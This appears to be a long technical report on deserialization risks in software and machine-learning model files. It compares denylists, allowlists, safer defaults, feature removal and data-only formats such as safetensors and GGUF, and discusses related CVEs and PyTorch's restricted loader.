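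Old flaws also stayed useful to attackers. NVD's *CVE-2015-4852* records that the original flaw entered the US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 3 November 2021, the day the catalogue opened.

WebLogic also accepted objects written as XML, and Oracle's experience there was similar at first. Trend Micro's *Remediating an RCE (CVE-2019-2729) in Oracle WebLogic* describes a denylist of XML elements that Oracle introduced after a flaw in 2017. In April 2019, attackers got through using an element missing from the list. Oracle added that element, but a substitute for it then bypassed the list. On 18 June 2019, Oracle replaced the denylist for this route with an allowlist, but it continued to use denylists for native Java objects, with the results described above.

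Jackson, a popular Java library for reading JSON, has a feature that lets a JSON file specify which class to instantiate. Developers have to switch it on, but the maintainers accepted some responsibility because their documentation had not warned of the danger. They began blocking gadget classes as people reported them.

By 2020 the list contained about 90 classes from 30 to 40 libraries, and Jackson's maintainers had concluded that maintaining it was no longer worth the effort. From September 2020 they considered only gadgets in Java itself or in libraries that at least 20 others depended on. During 2021 they raised that threshold in steps from 200 dependent libraries to 2,000, and at the end of the year they stopped accepting gadget reports.

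This was a reasonable way to ration volunteers' time but a poor measure of danger, because an attacker needs only one suitable library on the victim's machine, however few other people use it.

### Allowlists

A model loader could instead list the functions and classes it accepts, rather than those it blocks. It would then reject new dangerous ones without an update to the list, although it might also reject a harmless one that nobody had thought to include.

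For Java, this approach dates from 2013, when Pierre Ernst of IBM proposed look-ahead deserialization. A serialized Java object includes the name of its class, which the receiving program needs to rebuild the object. The name comes before the object's contents, so a look-ahead reader can check it against a list of allowed classes and stop before building anything that is not on the list. Java's ordinary type check happens only after the dangerous code has run.

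Early versions had gaps. In the programme entry for a later talk, *Fixing the Java Serialization mess*, Ernst promised to bypass the technique live and then present a stronger allowlist. One difficulty was that developers had to install the special reader wherever their program deserialized data, and a class that opened its own ordinary reader escaped the check.

Java's developers then built filtering into the language. *JEP 290* (Riggs, 2016), a formal proposal for changing Java, described a filter that Java calls before it creates each object. The filter can apply to a whole program, including libraries whose code the developer cannot change. It can also limit the size and complexity of incoming data. Oracle included the filter in Java 9 and also added it to Java 6, 7 and 8 in January 2017.

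JEP 290 explicitly left one job to others. It did not define which classes to allow.

*JEP 415* (Riggs, 2021) explains that a single filter for a large program had to cover every part of it, so it was usually too permissive or too restrictive. If the billing component needed one class and the login component another, each had to accept both. Java 17 therefore let developers supply code that chooses a filter each time the program deserializes data. Riggs argued that the application's developer was best placed to know what each component should receive.

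Developers do not always know which classes their application needs to deserialize. Sayar and colleagues examined whether an allowlist could be worked out from the code of ten vulnerable applications. All ten used types so general, such as a list of any objects, that the allowlist would have had to permit every serializable class. Developers could instead record which classes the program uses as it runs, but they would miss any not used during the recording, such as a class that appears only once a year.

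A permissive allowlist can also admit the code an attacker wants. *A Java Serialization Vulnerability* notes that a developer might well have allowed everything from Apache Commons, including the library behind the 2015 attacks. Even a strict allowlist can leave a program open to denial of service. Schneider points out that attackers can overload a program with ordinary lists and tables, which most allowlists have to permit. Seacord found that JEP 290's size limits stopped one such attack but not several others.

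Jackson introduced an allowlist in version 2.10, released in September 2019. Its new method for switching on the risky feature required developers to state which types they would accept. The software-security company Sonatype welcomed this as a "sufficient, holistic fix", but the old method still worked. Tomas Hoger noted in Red Hat's bug tracker that the maintainers were still adding denylist entries to 2.10 releases.

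XStream, a Java library that converts objects to and from XML, did not make an allowlist the default until version 1.4.18, in August 2021. It had offered one as an option for years, but Schneider reports that many developers did not know about it or left it unconfigured. By then, XStream's maintainers had concluded that no denylist could make the library secure for general use.

In June 2026, Jackson's allowlist was found to have a flaw dating back to version 2.10.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-54512* (2026) explains that when a file named a container, such as a list, together with the type of object it would hold, Jackson checked only the container. A type that wasn't on the allowlist could therefore get through inside a container that was. A related flaw affected arrays.

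An attacker still needed a suitable gadget on the victim's machine, and the developer had to have enabled the feature. HeroDevs' *CVE-2026-54512/54513* (2026) emphasises that the flaws nevertheless affected people who had followed the project's own security advice. HeroDevs is right about this, though it sells support for outdated software and so has an interest in making the problem sound serious. Jackson's maintainers released corrected versions on 4 June. Applications that cannot move off unsupported versions have no free fix.

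### Counting the follow-ups

The Jackson library used both a denylist and an allowlist, so the two can be compared fairly directly. The denylist needed about 90 entries by 2020, while the allowlist needed two known security repairs between September 2019 and June 2026.

XStream's record supports the same conclusion. In the five releases from November 2020 to August 2021, its developers addressed 29 numbered vulnerabilities while the denylist was still the default. In the three releases after the default changed, up to November 2024, they addressed four, all of which allowed denial of service.

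These figures do not show that allowlists are many times safer. They measure different things, since an entry on Jackson's denylist blocks one class, while each of the 2026 flaws let an attacker evade the whole allowlist in certain setups. Jackson's maintainers also stopped accepting new gadget reports after 2021, so the count would have ended even if attackers had kept finding gadgets. When an application's developer writes an allowlist that is too broad, the mistake belongs to the application and does not appear in the library's record.

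A low count may also mean that few people were looking. The hole in Jackson's allowlist went unreported for more than six and a half years, even though Jackson is one of the most widely used Java libraries.

The counts do support a more modest conclusion, which is that denylists and allowlists need different kinds of maintenance. Developers have to add to a denylist whenever somebody discovers a dangerous class, and those discoveries have no obvious end. An allowlist needs repair when its checking code has a bug or the program's legitimate needs change, and developers can at least find both problems by studying their own software.

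### Safer defaults

Many programmers call whichever function appears first in the documentation and never decide what a file should be allowed to do when it is loaded. Changing the default protects them even if they know nothing about gadgets. But the library's developers have to know which uses depend on the old behavior, or accept that some programs will break.

PyYAML, the usual Python library for reading YAML files, had a safe function that built only basic values such as numbers, strings and lists. It also had a function with a shorter, more obvious name, "load", which could build almost any Python object and so run code. In 2018 PyYAML's developers tried to make "load" safe, but withdrew the release after it caused problems for existing users.

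Version 5.1, released in March 2019, introduced a compromise for programmers who called "load" without choosing a loader. They got a warning and a new default loader, which was meant to support more of Python's types than the safe function while preventing a file from running arbitrary code. Files could still run code, so the developers blocked one way of doing this in version 5.2 and another in 5.3.1. They then found the second fix incomplete and removed more of the loader's abilities in 5.4. Version 6.0, released in October 2021, required programmers to choose a loader whenever they called "load".

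The middle option failed because, like a denylist, it depended on separating harmless Python objects from dangerous ones. The safe function had avoided this problem by building no special objects.

NumPy, the Python library that most scientific software uses for arrays of numbers, made a simpler change in April 2019, when version 1.16.3 stopped loading pickles unless the programmer explicitly permitted them. NumPy's file format stores numbers as plain data but uses pickle for arrays that contain other Python objects, and the loading function in earlier versions ran those pickles by default.

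This default has lasted, and it did not affect most users because ordinary numerical arrays never needed pickle. The users it did affect often turned the protection off. When one of the standard practice datasets in Keras, a library for building neural networks, stopped loading, the Keras developers restored it by permitting pickles for that file. That was defensible because they had published the file themselves. But the same one-word change became common advice online for anyone who saw the error message, regardless of where their file had come from.

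PyTorch changed its default in 2025. In each case, the protection lasts only while users have little reason to turn it off.

### Removing the feature

Microsoft took a more drastic approach with BinaryFormatter, which was the standard way to save .NET objects as bytes for two decades. The company had concluded that it could not be secure with untrusted data, even when a program tried to restrict the types it would build.

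Removing a feature avoids the need to list gadgets or permitted classes, but developers must find everything that still depends on it, including old files that users may want to open. Microsoft gave developers several years to move away from BinaryFormatter. It marked the main functions as obsolete in .NET 5 in 2020 and disabled them by default in most kinds of project in .NET 8. In .NET 9, released in November 2024, it removed the working code, so programs that call BinaryFormatter get an error. Microsoft also supplied a reader that lets programs recover data from old files without rebuilding the objects in them.

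A developer can still restore BinaryFormatter by installing a separate, unsupported package, but a new program no longer acquires the risk by accident.

Removing BinaryFormatter from a new version of .NET does not protect products built on an old one. Windows includes an older branch, .NET Framework, which still contains BinaryFormatter. Windows Server Update Services (WSUS), which organizations use to distribute Microsoft's updates to their own computers, was one program that still used it. Microsoft announced in September 2024 that it would stop developing WSUS, but it continued to support the product and many organizations continued to run it.

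In October 2025, Microsoft disclosed that an attacker could run code on a WSUS server without logging in (CVE-2025-59287). The server decrypted data received from the network and passed it to BinaryFormatter. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 October, found that it did not fully fix the flaw, and released an emergency update on 23 October. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by the following day. A compromised WSUS server is especially worrying because other machines get their updates from it.

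By then, BinaryFormatter had been gone from the current version of .NET for almost a year. The removal held where it applied, but the attack came through a product it had never covered.

### Authenticating the bytes

A program can also keep using a dangerous format but accept only data that it wrote itself. ASP.NET, Microsoft's toolkit for building websites, does this with view state, a record of what a page's forms and controls contain. The server sends the record to the visitor's browser, which returns it with the next click. The record can contain serialized objects, and the visitor can change it before it goes back to the server.

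To detect changes, the server uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the record, then sends both. When the record returns, the server recalculates the code and rejects the record if the codes differ. Someone without the key cannot produce a valid code for altered data. Since 2014, Microsoft has not let websites switch this check off.

The method requires no knowledge of gadgets or classes, only a key that stays secret. If the key leaks, the check offers no protection, because the server will accept an attacker's objects as its own.

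Keys have leaked in several ways. In 2020, researchers disclosed that installations of Exchange, Microsoft's email server, all used the same built-in key, so anyone with a copy of the software could find it. An attacker with an ordinary user's password could then use it to take over the server. In February 2025, Microsoft reported more than 3,000 publicly available keys, many of them in code samples that developers had copied into real websites. At least one attacker had already used such a key.

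The most damaging case involved SharePoint, which organizations use to store and share documents. In May 2025, a researcher demonstrated an attack on it at a hacking contest, and Microsoft patched the flaws on 8 July. Attackers found a way around the patches, and on 18 July the Dutch security company Eye Security noticed them breaking into SharePoint servers on a large scale. Microsoft began releasing emergency updates two days later. The attacks affected servers that organizations ran themselves, not Microsoft's online service.

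The intruders got in without a password, partly through another deserialization flaw, and copied the servers' keys. With the keys, they could write view state containing hostile objects and calculate a valid code for it. Microsoft's emergency updates closed the original way in, but anyone with a server's stolen keys could still attack it until its owner replaced them. Microsoft therefore told customers to replace their keys as well as install the updates.

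## Choosing a file format for the weights

Microsoft needed years to remove BinaryFormatter from .NET because developers had used it to save every kind of object. Model weights are an easier case because they are grids of numbers, each with a name and a shape, and loading them never requires calling a function named in the file. A publisher can therefore save them in a format that cannot contain instructions.

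The most widely used format of this kind is safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022.

### The layout of a safetensors file

A safetensors file has three parts, according to the format's documentation, Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*. The first eight bytes hold a whole number, N. The next N bytes are the header, JSON text that lists the tensors. The rest of the file holds the tensors' raw numbers, one tensor after another.

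For each tensor, the header gives a name, a number type, a shape and two offsets for where its bytes begin and end. Both offsets are relative to the start of the raw numbers, not the start of the file. Publishers can add remarks under a reserved name, but only as plain text. The header has no field for a class or a function, so a program reading it has nothing to import or call.

Take a model with two tensors. Tensor a is a grid of 2 by 3 numbers of 32 bits (4 bytes) each, which makes 24 bytes. Tensor b is a row of four numbers of 16 bits (2 bytes) each, which makes 8. The whole file is therefore 8 + N + 32 bytes long. This is its header:

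```
{"a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]},"b":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[4],"data_offsets":[24,32]}}
```

That text is 112 characters long, so N is 112 and the file has 152 bytes.

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 112 |
| 8–119 | The header |
| 120–143 | The six numbers of tensor a |
| 144–151 | The four numbers of tensor b |

A program that needs only b can read the header, skip to byte 144 and fetch eight bytes. This is very useful when a large model is split across several processors, since each needs only part of the weights. Hugging Face reports that loading BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds with safetensors and ten minutes with ordinary PyTorch files. Faster loading gave many people a reason to switch besides security.

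### Which files the reader rejects

A file without instructions can still exploit a reader that accepts a false length, as the WebP flaw showed, and a safetensors header consists largely of lengths. Hugging Face's own reader, written in Rust, checks them before it returns any tensor. Its source code, docs.rs' *tensor.rs*, defines a separate error for most kinds of malformed file. Any of the following changes to the 152-byte example would make the reader stop.

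| Change to the example | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|
| The file ends after five bytes | The length field is incomplete |
| The length field contains 5 billion | A header may not exceed 100 million bytes |
| The length field contains 200 | The header would run past the end of the file |
| The header is not valid JSON | The reader cannot tell what the file holds |
| The offsets of b become 20 and 28 | b overlaps a |
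| The offsets of b become 28 and 36 | Four bytes between a and b belong to no tensor |
| The shape of a becomes 2 by 4 | That shape needs 32 bytes, and the offsets allow 24 |
| The shape of a contains enormous numbers | The size calculation overflows |
| Someone adds ten bytes at the end | The header accounts for 152 bytes, and the file has 162 |

Without a check that the shape matches the offsets, a program expecting a 2-by-4 grid would read eight bytes too many, in this case from b. If a were the last tensor in the file, the program would read whatever came next in memory.

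The ban on overlaps limits how much memory a file can use. Otherwise a header could list a thousand tensors that all pointed to the same bytes, and loading a small file would fill the machine's memory. The limit on header size has a similar purpose, since a very large JSON header takes a lot of time and memory to process.

To find out how many numbers a tensor holds, the program reading the file multiplies the dimensions in the tensor's shape. If the product is too large for the space reserved for it, the result can overflow, wrapping round past zero to a small number. That number might match the offsets, and the file would then look valid.

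The reader does not check the weight values, which may include infinities or NaN ("not a number"). According to the documentation, the header should begin with an opening brace, but the source code has that check disabled. The release notes in GitHub's *Bump safetensors from 0.7.0 to 0.8.0* (2026) describe the reader as now deliberately accepting spaces before the brace. A file with such spaces would load in the standard reader but might fail in a stricter one. That difference is harmless, but the format's auditors had already pointed out that disagreements between readers can have worse results.

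### The audit of March 2023

Two consultants from Trail of Bits spent two person-weeks reviewing the safetensors library from 20 to 24 March 2023. Hugging Face had arranged the audit with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Stability AI, a company that makes image generators. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes how the consultants read the code, ran automated tools on it and tested it with randomly generated data. The review covered one version of the Rust library and its Python interface, but not the Hugging Face hub or the many programs that load models through the library.

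The reviewers reported ten problems. They rated none as high severity, three as medium, three as low and three as informational, and could not rate the last one. They found no way for a safetensors file to run code through the software that reads it.

The first medium-severity problem was that the reader did not check whether the header accounted for the whole file. Anyone could append data to a valid file, including a complete file in another format. The consultants built valid safetensors models that were also valid PDF, ZIP or Keras files. Two programs could open the same file and load different models, so a company might test a harmless model and deploy the other one. The consultants published their report as a PDF that is also a ZIP archive containing four such files.

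The second was the overflow described above, which the reader did not yet guard against. The third was that the library's tests exercised over 87% of its code but few used malformed files, so nobody knew much about how the library would respond to an attacker.

A low-severity finding concerned duplicate names in a header. JSON's rules do not specify how a program should handle them. The consultants reported that Hugging Face's reader rejected them, while most JSON software silently keeps either the first or the last, so the same file could produce different weights in different programs.

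On 26 April the consultants checked the repairs and counted nine of the ten problems as resolved. In the tenth case, Hugging Face had banned tensors containing no numbers but withdrew the ban because PyTorch produces them. The reader now rejects extra data and checks its arithmetic. The nine also included duplicate names and infinite values, for which Hugging Face changed only the documentation. The problem the consultants could not rate was in a script for converting PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors. The script opened the pickle without restrictions, so a hostile checkpoint could run code on the machine doing the conversion. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message.

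The consultants also recommended two larger changes, which Hugging Face has not made. They wanted a future version to replace JSON with a simpler binary layout, and each file to begin with an identifying mark and a version number. People were already exchanging safetensors files, so any change to the layout would have been disruptive.

The sponsors announced the result in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The title goes further than the audit's findings. The consultants rated the library's arithmetic, data handling and documentation as weak, and cautioned that their list of flaws should not be considered complete. The sponsors concede in the announcement that nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

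The consultants who audited Hugging Face's safetensors library had little code to review. Hugging Face put it at about 400 lines, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, a general format for scientific data that many older models use. Two people can read 400 lines closely in a week. A similar audit of pickle would have been pointless, because its most dangerous behavior, running arbitrary code when a file is loaded, is already documented.

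### Later flaws and a new owner

Two later reports describe flaws in other software that handles safetensors files. *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ* describes an independent reader, written in C, that omits one of the offset checks, so a malformed file can make it read past the end of the data. OSV's *Diffusers Path Traversal via weight_map Arbitrary File Read* covers Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. A model split across several files comes with an index of its tensors, and versions of Diffusers up to 0.39.0 accepted an index that pointed outside the model's folder. A hostile repository could therefore make the library read safetensors files from elsewhere on the user's disk.

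The format was sound in both cases, but the first program did not enforce the format's rules, and the second trusted a different file in the same repository. Someone who accepts only safetensors files still needs to know which program will read them.

On 8 April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) reported that Safetensors had joined the PyTorch Foundation. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the repository, while the format's two main developers at Hugging Face still run the project day to day. The file layout did not change. Five months later, Nvidia announced that it was buying Hugging Face. If the sale goes through, Nvidia will own the largest model hub but will not control the format.

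Hugging Face is also working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch itself can use safetensors to save models. This could improve security more than any of the format's technical features, because most people save models with whatever function PyTorch provides.

### GGUF

People who run language models on their own computers mostly use GGUF. professor-moody's *GGUF Format* lists llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio among dozens of programs that read GGUF files. The format's designers wanted a single file to hold everything needed to run a model, so it stores the settings and chat template along with the weights.

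According to the specification, which Debian's *gguf.md* reproduces, a file begins with 24 bytes that hold the letters GGUF, a version number, the number of tensors and the number of settings. The settings come next, each with a name, a type code and a value. There are 13 types, including text and lists, and a list can contain other lists. Then there is a record for each tensor, with its name, dimensions, number type and position. The tensors' values are at the end of the file.

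By default, GGUF requires each tensor to start at a multiple of 32 bytes. Tensor a in the example takes up 24 bytes, so the writer adds eight bytes of padding before b. A GGUF reader therefore cannot apply the safetensors rule that every byte of data must belong to a tensor.

A GGUF file starts with identifying letters and a version number, both of which the auditors wanted for safetensors. In other ways, GGUF is harder to read safely. It has more kinds of value, many with their own lengths, and the usual reader is written in C++, which does not stop a program from writing outside its allocated memory. That reader has also spread well beyond its original project. Searchfox, a tool for browsing Mozilla's code, shows a copy in Firefox's source code.

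Researchers have repeatedly found memory errors in llama.cpp's code for reading GGUF files. In early 2024, Cisco's Talos group disclosed five, and researchers at Databricks published a similar set. Typically, a file declared a huge number of settings or tensors. The reader multiplied that number by the size of one entry to calculate how much memory to reserve, but the product wrapped around to a much smaller number, so it reserved too little. It then wrote entries past the end of the reserved memory, which could let an attacker run code.

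The maintainers added checks, but in July 2025 they fixed another overflow in the same reader (CVE-2025-53630). That fix missed some places where the calculation could go wrong, and they fixed those in 2026 (CVE-2026-27940).

Dahlgren and colleagues found nearly the same arithmetic mistake in safetensors, but a Rust program stops when it tries to read outside a tensor's data, so the attack causes a crash, while a C++ program may continue with corrupted memory. Two formats that contain no executable instructions can therefore expose users to quite different risks if their readers are written in different languages.

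None of this is a reason to prefer pickle to GGUF. An attacker can use an unrestricted pickle without finding any bug, whereas an attack through a GGUF file requires a bug in the victim's version of the software, which an update removes.

### Formats that describe a computation

A safetensors file is of little use without software that defines the structure of the network. Some other formats include the structure, so a phone app or a web server can run the model without its original code. Such a file has to describe a computation, and the risk depends on which operations it can specify.

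| Format | What a file can make its reader do |
|---|---|
| safetensors | Load named grids of numbers |
| GGUF | Load numbers and settings, and pass on a chat template that runs later |
| NumPy | Load a grid of numbers, or run a pickle if the user permits it |
| ONNX | Run a network built from standard operations, and load weights from other files |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Run a network built from TensorFlow's operations, some of which read and write files |
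| TorchScript | Run a program in a restricted form of Python, using PyTorch's operations |
| Keras | Build layers from classes named in the file, and run Python code stored in it if safe mode is off |
| Pickle | Import and call almost anything in the reader's Python installation |

NumPy files are nearly as simple as safetensors files, except when they contain arrays that need pickle. According to Hugging Face's documentation, NumPy's format also does not support bfloat16, a compact number type common in AI, and its compressed version is vulnerable to "zip bombs", small archives that expand to an enormous size.

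ONNX is an exchange format that many AI companies support. An ONNX file describes a network of standard operations, such as matrix multiplication. It cannot supply the code for a new operation, so the user would have to install that code separately. But it can refer to other files that contain its weights, and this has led to vulnerabilities similar to the Diffusers flaw. In 2024, ONNX's developers fixed one that let a model read files outside its folder (CVE-2024-27318). The attack bypassed their 2022 fix for the same problem.

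TorchScript was PyTorch's way of saving a model together with its program. PyTorch's own interpreter runs the program text stored in the file. This is more restricted than pickle because the program cannot import arbitrary Python modules, but using the model still means running code from the file.

Experts disagree about how safe some of these formats are. Hugging Face's comparison, which its author calls "very personal and probably biased", rates SavedModel and HDF5 as safe. Kellas and colleagues place SavedModel and ONNX between the safe formats and pickle, and list HDF5 and TorchScript with pickle among the formats that permit executable content. Qin and colleagues class Protocol Buffers, the encoding beneath both ONNX and SavedModel, as data-only.

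Much of the disagreement over which formats are safe comes from confusing a file's encoding with the program that loads it. Protocol Buffers, like JSON, only encodes data, but TensorFlow interprets some of that data as operations to run. HDF5 also just stores arrays and metadata, but older Keras models use the metadata to describe their layers, and that description can include code. A program that reads only the arrays can therefore load an HDF5 file safely, while Keras might run code stored in it.

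### Keras and its safe mode

Keras lets programmers build a network by stacking ready-made layers. If none of these does what they want, they can deliberately add their own code to the model by wrapping a Python function in a Lambda layer. Keras saves the compiled function in the model file and restores it, ready to run, when someone else loads the model.

In April 2024, CERT/CC published an advisory about Keras Lambda layers, which can store arbitrary Python functions in a model file. Keras versions before 2.13 restored these functions without requiring the user's permission. Since version 2.13, Keras has loaded its newer file format in a "safe mode" that rejects Lambda layers unless the user turns it off.

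Safe mode had several holes. A Keras file contains a JSON description of its layers, and in March 2025 Keras disclosed that this description could specify functions from any Python module, which Keras would call even in safe mode (CVE-2025-1550). The developers restricted which modules a file could specify, but a bypass disclosed in August used functions in Keras itself that were still allowed (CVE-2025-8747). A September disclosure showed that safe mode had no effect on models in the older HDF5 format, although Keras accepted the setting without a warning (CVE-2025-9905). Another flaw, disclosed in October, was in a layer that wraps part of a PyTorch model and restored that part from a pickle (CVE-2025-49655). In early 2026, the developers addressed flaws that let a file exhaust a machine's memory or read other files on its disk.

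The Keras developers, like those behind PyYAML's compromise loader, wanted to keep a flexible format and block only its harmful uses, but people kept finding more harmful uses. Each Keras repair was sensible, but a publisher who needs to share only weights can avoid the problem by saving them in safetensors and letting users build the network from code they already have.

### When the maintainers call it a feature

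Keras's developers accepted that these reports described flaws because they had promised that loading a file in safe mode would not run its code. TensorFlow's developers make no such promise. Their security policy describes models as programs that TensorFlow runs, and treats opening an untrusted model as running untrusted code. If a model uses an operation that writes files, and a file appears on the disk, TensorFlow is working as designed. Under the policy, a vulnerability is behavior outside an operation's specification, such as a multiplication that lets someone take over the machine. Users who want to run strangers' models should isolate them.

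Some researchers describe behavior that a file format permits as an attack. In *My Model is Malware to You* (2025), Zhu and colleagues searched TensorFlow for operations that survive in a saved model and examined what each could do. They used 20 of these operations to build demonstration attacks that leaked files, revealed the victim's network address or ran code chosen by the attacker. None of the attacks needed a bug, and the scanners they tried, including Hugging Face's, detected none of them.

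TensorFlow's developers and the researchers agree about the facts. The developers are right that nobody can fix this without removing operations that legitimate models use, and stating this in a policy is better than offering a safe mode that doesn't work. But the researchers are also right that most users think of a model as data. PyTorch's maintainers gave Trail of Bits a similar answer in 2021, which left the same gap between what the software does and what people expect.

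The dispute also distorts comparisons based on vulnerability counts. Keras received several CVEs in 2025 for failing to stop files from running code, while SavedModel and pickle receive none for allowing files to do comparable things. A reader who ranked the three formats by their published flaws might conclude that Keras was the most dangerous.

### Why two surveys of pickle do not make a trend

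Kellas and colleagues found pickle in use in 44.9% of 16,661 popular repositories, and about a year later Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of 10,023. The later survey covered only repositories created after the earlier count, so the two have none in common, and the difference does not show that pickle use fell by four-fifths.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a hub has 10,000 popular old repositories, 45% of them with pickles, and gains 10,000 new ones, 9% of them with pickles. If the old repositories don't change, a survey of the whole hub would show pickles in 27% of repositories, even though the risk to someone downloading an old model is the same as before.

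The researchers also identified pickles differently. Kellas and colleagues used file extensions. Qin and colleagues first used extensions to find 10,125 suspected pickles. They accepted Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 of these and checked the other 1,266 themselves, finding that 580 could be loaded without pickle. Using extensions alone may therefore have raised the earlier figure somewhat, though not nearly enough to explain the difference.

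Measuring a trend requires applying one method to the same kind of sample on several dates. Kellas and colleagues did this ten times between January 2023 and March 2025 and found that monthly downloads of repositories containing pickles rose. The number of popular repositories also grew over that period, from 2,296 to 16,661, so pickle's share could have fallen even though downloads rose.

### Conversion requests that owners ignored

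Hugging Face offers an online tool to make it easier for owners of old repositories to convert their weights to safetensors. Anyone can give the tool the address of a public repository that contains a PyTorch checkpoint. The tool makes a safetensors copy and sends the owner a pull request, a proposal to add the new file, which the owner can accept with a click.

For *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) collected 43,596 of these requests. Owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024, and was 93% for requests involving Hugging Face staff.

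The researchers suggest that many developers distrust the tool or do not want to use it. They have little evidence of distrust, since only 27 of the requests had comments from two or more people. In those discussions, developers wanted to confirm that the converted model behaved like the original, and some reported corrupted files or worse results. That worry is reasonable, but it is weak evidence about the tens of thousands of owners who said nothing. Because strangers can request a conversion, many owners had never asked for one, and some had probably stopped maintaining their models years earlier.

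Casey and colleagues also followed 1,032 repositories with more active owners, all created before safetensors existed and changed during 2024. Of the 418 updates that added safetensors files, 95.7% came from accepting one of the tool's requests, so very few of these older models would have had a safe copy without it. One developer in the discussions valued the format more for faster loading than for safety.

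In 98.7% of the converted repositories, the unsafe PyTorch file remained alongside the safe copy. The researchers advise owners to delete it, partly because someone may load it by accident and partly because the two copies can end up with different weights. If an owner updates only one file, two people can download the same model and get different results. Some owners keep the old file so that older software can load the model, but a new model has no older programs depending on it.

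Users cannot choose the format in which a model's owner publishes the weights. According to Kellas and colleagues, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in March 2025 were available only as pickles, so anyone who wanted one of them had to find a safer way to open it.

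## Loading a checkpoint that exists only as a pickle

If a publisher offers a model only as a pickle, the user's best option is to find a copy in a data-only format. Otherwise, they can convert the pickle on an isolated machine, open it with a restricted loader, or do without the model.

A data-only copy may exist even if the repository's file list shows only a pickle. If the owner has left open a pull request from Hugging Face's conversion tool, that request contains one. Another user may have published a conversion. The person downloading any such copy has to check that it holds the original weights.

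Converting a pickle to safetensors means loading it, so the conversion should happen on a machine with no passwords, private files or network connection. Afterwards, the owner should erase everything on the machine except the safetensors file. PyTorch's security policy, reproduced in Debian's *SECURITY.md*, also advises running untrusted models in an isolated environment. The new file would be safe to open, but hostile code could still have changed the weights during the conversion, so it might not contain the model that the publisher trained.

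Conversion is better than relying on a restricted loader because it exposes one disposable machine once, while the loader has to work every time anyone opens the file. Users can also do the conversion with the restricted loader. But some libraries save whole Python objects along with the weights and rely on loading them back, so their users cannot easily stop using pickle.

### How PyTorch's restricted loader works

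PyTorch's developers added a restricted loader in version 1.13, in late 2022, as an option of torch.load called weights_only. It uses a rewritten pickle machine whose import, invoke and alter operations can do much less.

PyTorch's restricted loader does not import the functions and classes that a pickle names. It looks up each name in a table of permitted ones and raises an error if the name is missing. It can call only what is in the table, and it can overwrite the state only of tensors, model parameters, ordered dictionaries and any types the user has added to the table.

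The short original list in PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)* covers Python's basic values, such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, and PyTorch's own tensors, parameters, sizes and storages (blocks of stored numbers). That is enough for a state dict, the dictionary of named weights. The pickle for a typical state dict refers to an ordered dictionary, a storage type and a function that rebuilds a tensor from stored numbers, all of which the loader permits. If a hostile pickle names a function that runs operating-system commands, the loader stops at that name, before the function is called.

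For more than two years, programmers had to switch this protection on themselves. PyTorch 2.4 began warning that the default would change, and the new default entered the daily test builds in November 2024. The announcement, *BC-Breaking Change* by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, cited a recent attack as an example of the danger. An intern at ByteDance had attacked model training on a large cluster, partly by putting malicious code into checkpoints. The advice to load only trusted files would have been little help, since the files came from inside the company.

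The new default reached ordinary users with version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025). Kellas and colleagues date the change to November 2024, when it reached the test builds. The default applies only when a program leaves the option unset, so a program that explicitly asks for unrestricted loading is unaffected.

### Two flaws in the loader

On 18 April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that a malicious model could run code even when a program used the restricted loader. The loading function could pass certain files to another loader that did not use the allowlist. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected versions up to and including 2.5.1, and OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. In the advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), Ji'an Zhou, who discovered the flaw, noted that PyTorch's documentation described this way of loading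 as safe.

Version 2.6.0 had already fixed the flaw, so anyone who had installed it got both the new default and a working version of the protection. Those still exposed included careful users of older versions who had turned the protection on themselves.

Those careful users included the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, who had fixed an earlier flaw by turning on weights_only. Their later advisory, reproduced in Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*, explains that this fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, and that vLLM installed version 2.5.1 by default.

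CVE-2026-24747, which has a severity score of 8.8, became public on 27 January 2026. The restricted loader did not properly check some of a file's instructions and stated sizes, according to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), which also credits Zhou. A malicious checkpoint could therefore corrupt the program's memory, which might let an attacker run code. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists version 2.10.0 as the fix. PyTorch had announced that version six days before the flaw became public.

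This is the same kind of mistake that researchers found in software that reads WebP images and GGUF models. PyTorch's developers had warned of the possibility three months before the disclosure, in a list of the loader's limits that they added to the documentation. In the current documentation, they say that they try to prevent memory corruption but that it "might still be possible", and that the loader does not protect against denial of service. Even a file that loads correctly can cause trouble later, for instance if a program uses its values as positions in memory without checking them.

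Older software may still have the flaw. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, as vulnerable. One, version 2.6.0, restricts pickles by default but lacks the 2026 fix. The other, version 1.13.1, restricts them only if a program turns the restriction on.

### A bad list and a bad lock

A restricted loader can fail because its allowlist includes a function that an attacker can misuse, or because the code that enforces the list has a bug. Both published flaws in PyTorch's restricted loader were enforcement bugs, as was the flaw in Jackson's allowlist that its maintainers fixed in June 2026.

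A bug in enforcement affects everyone who runs that version, but developers can usually fix it without stopping legitimate models from loading. An allowlist entry that permits too much is harder to remove, because legitimate models may depend on it. If a user added the entry only on their own computer, public advisories won't mention it and updates won't remove it.

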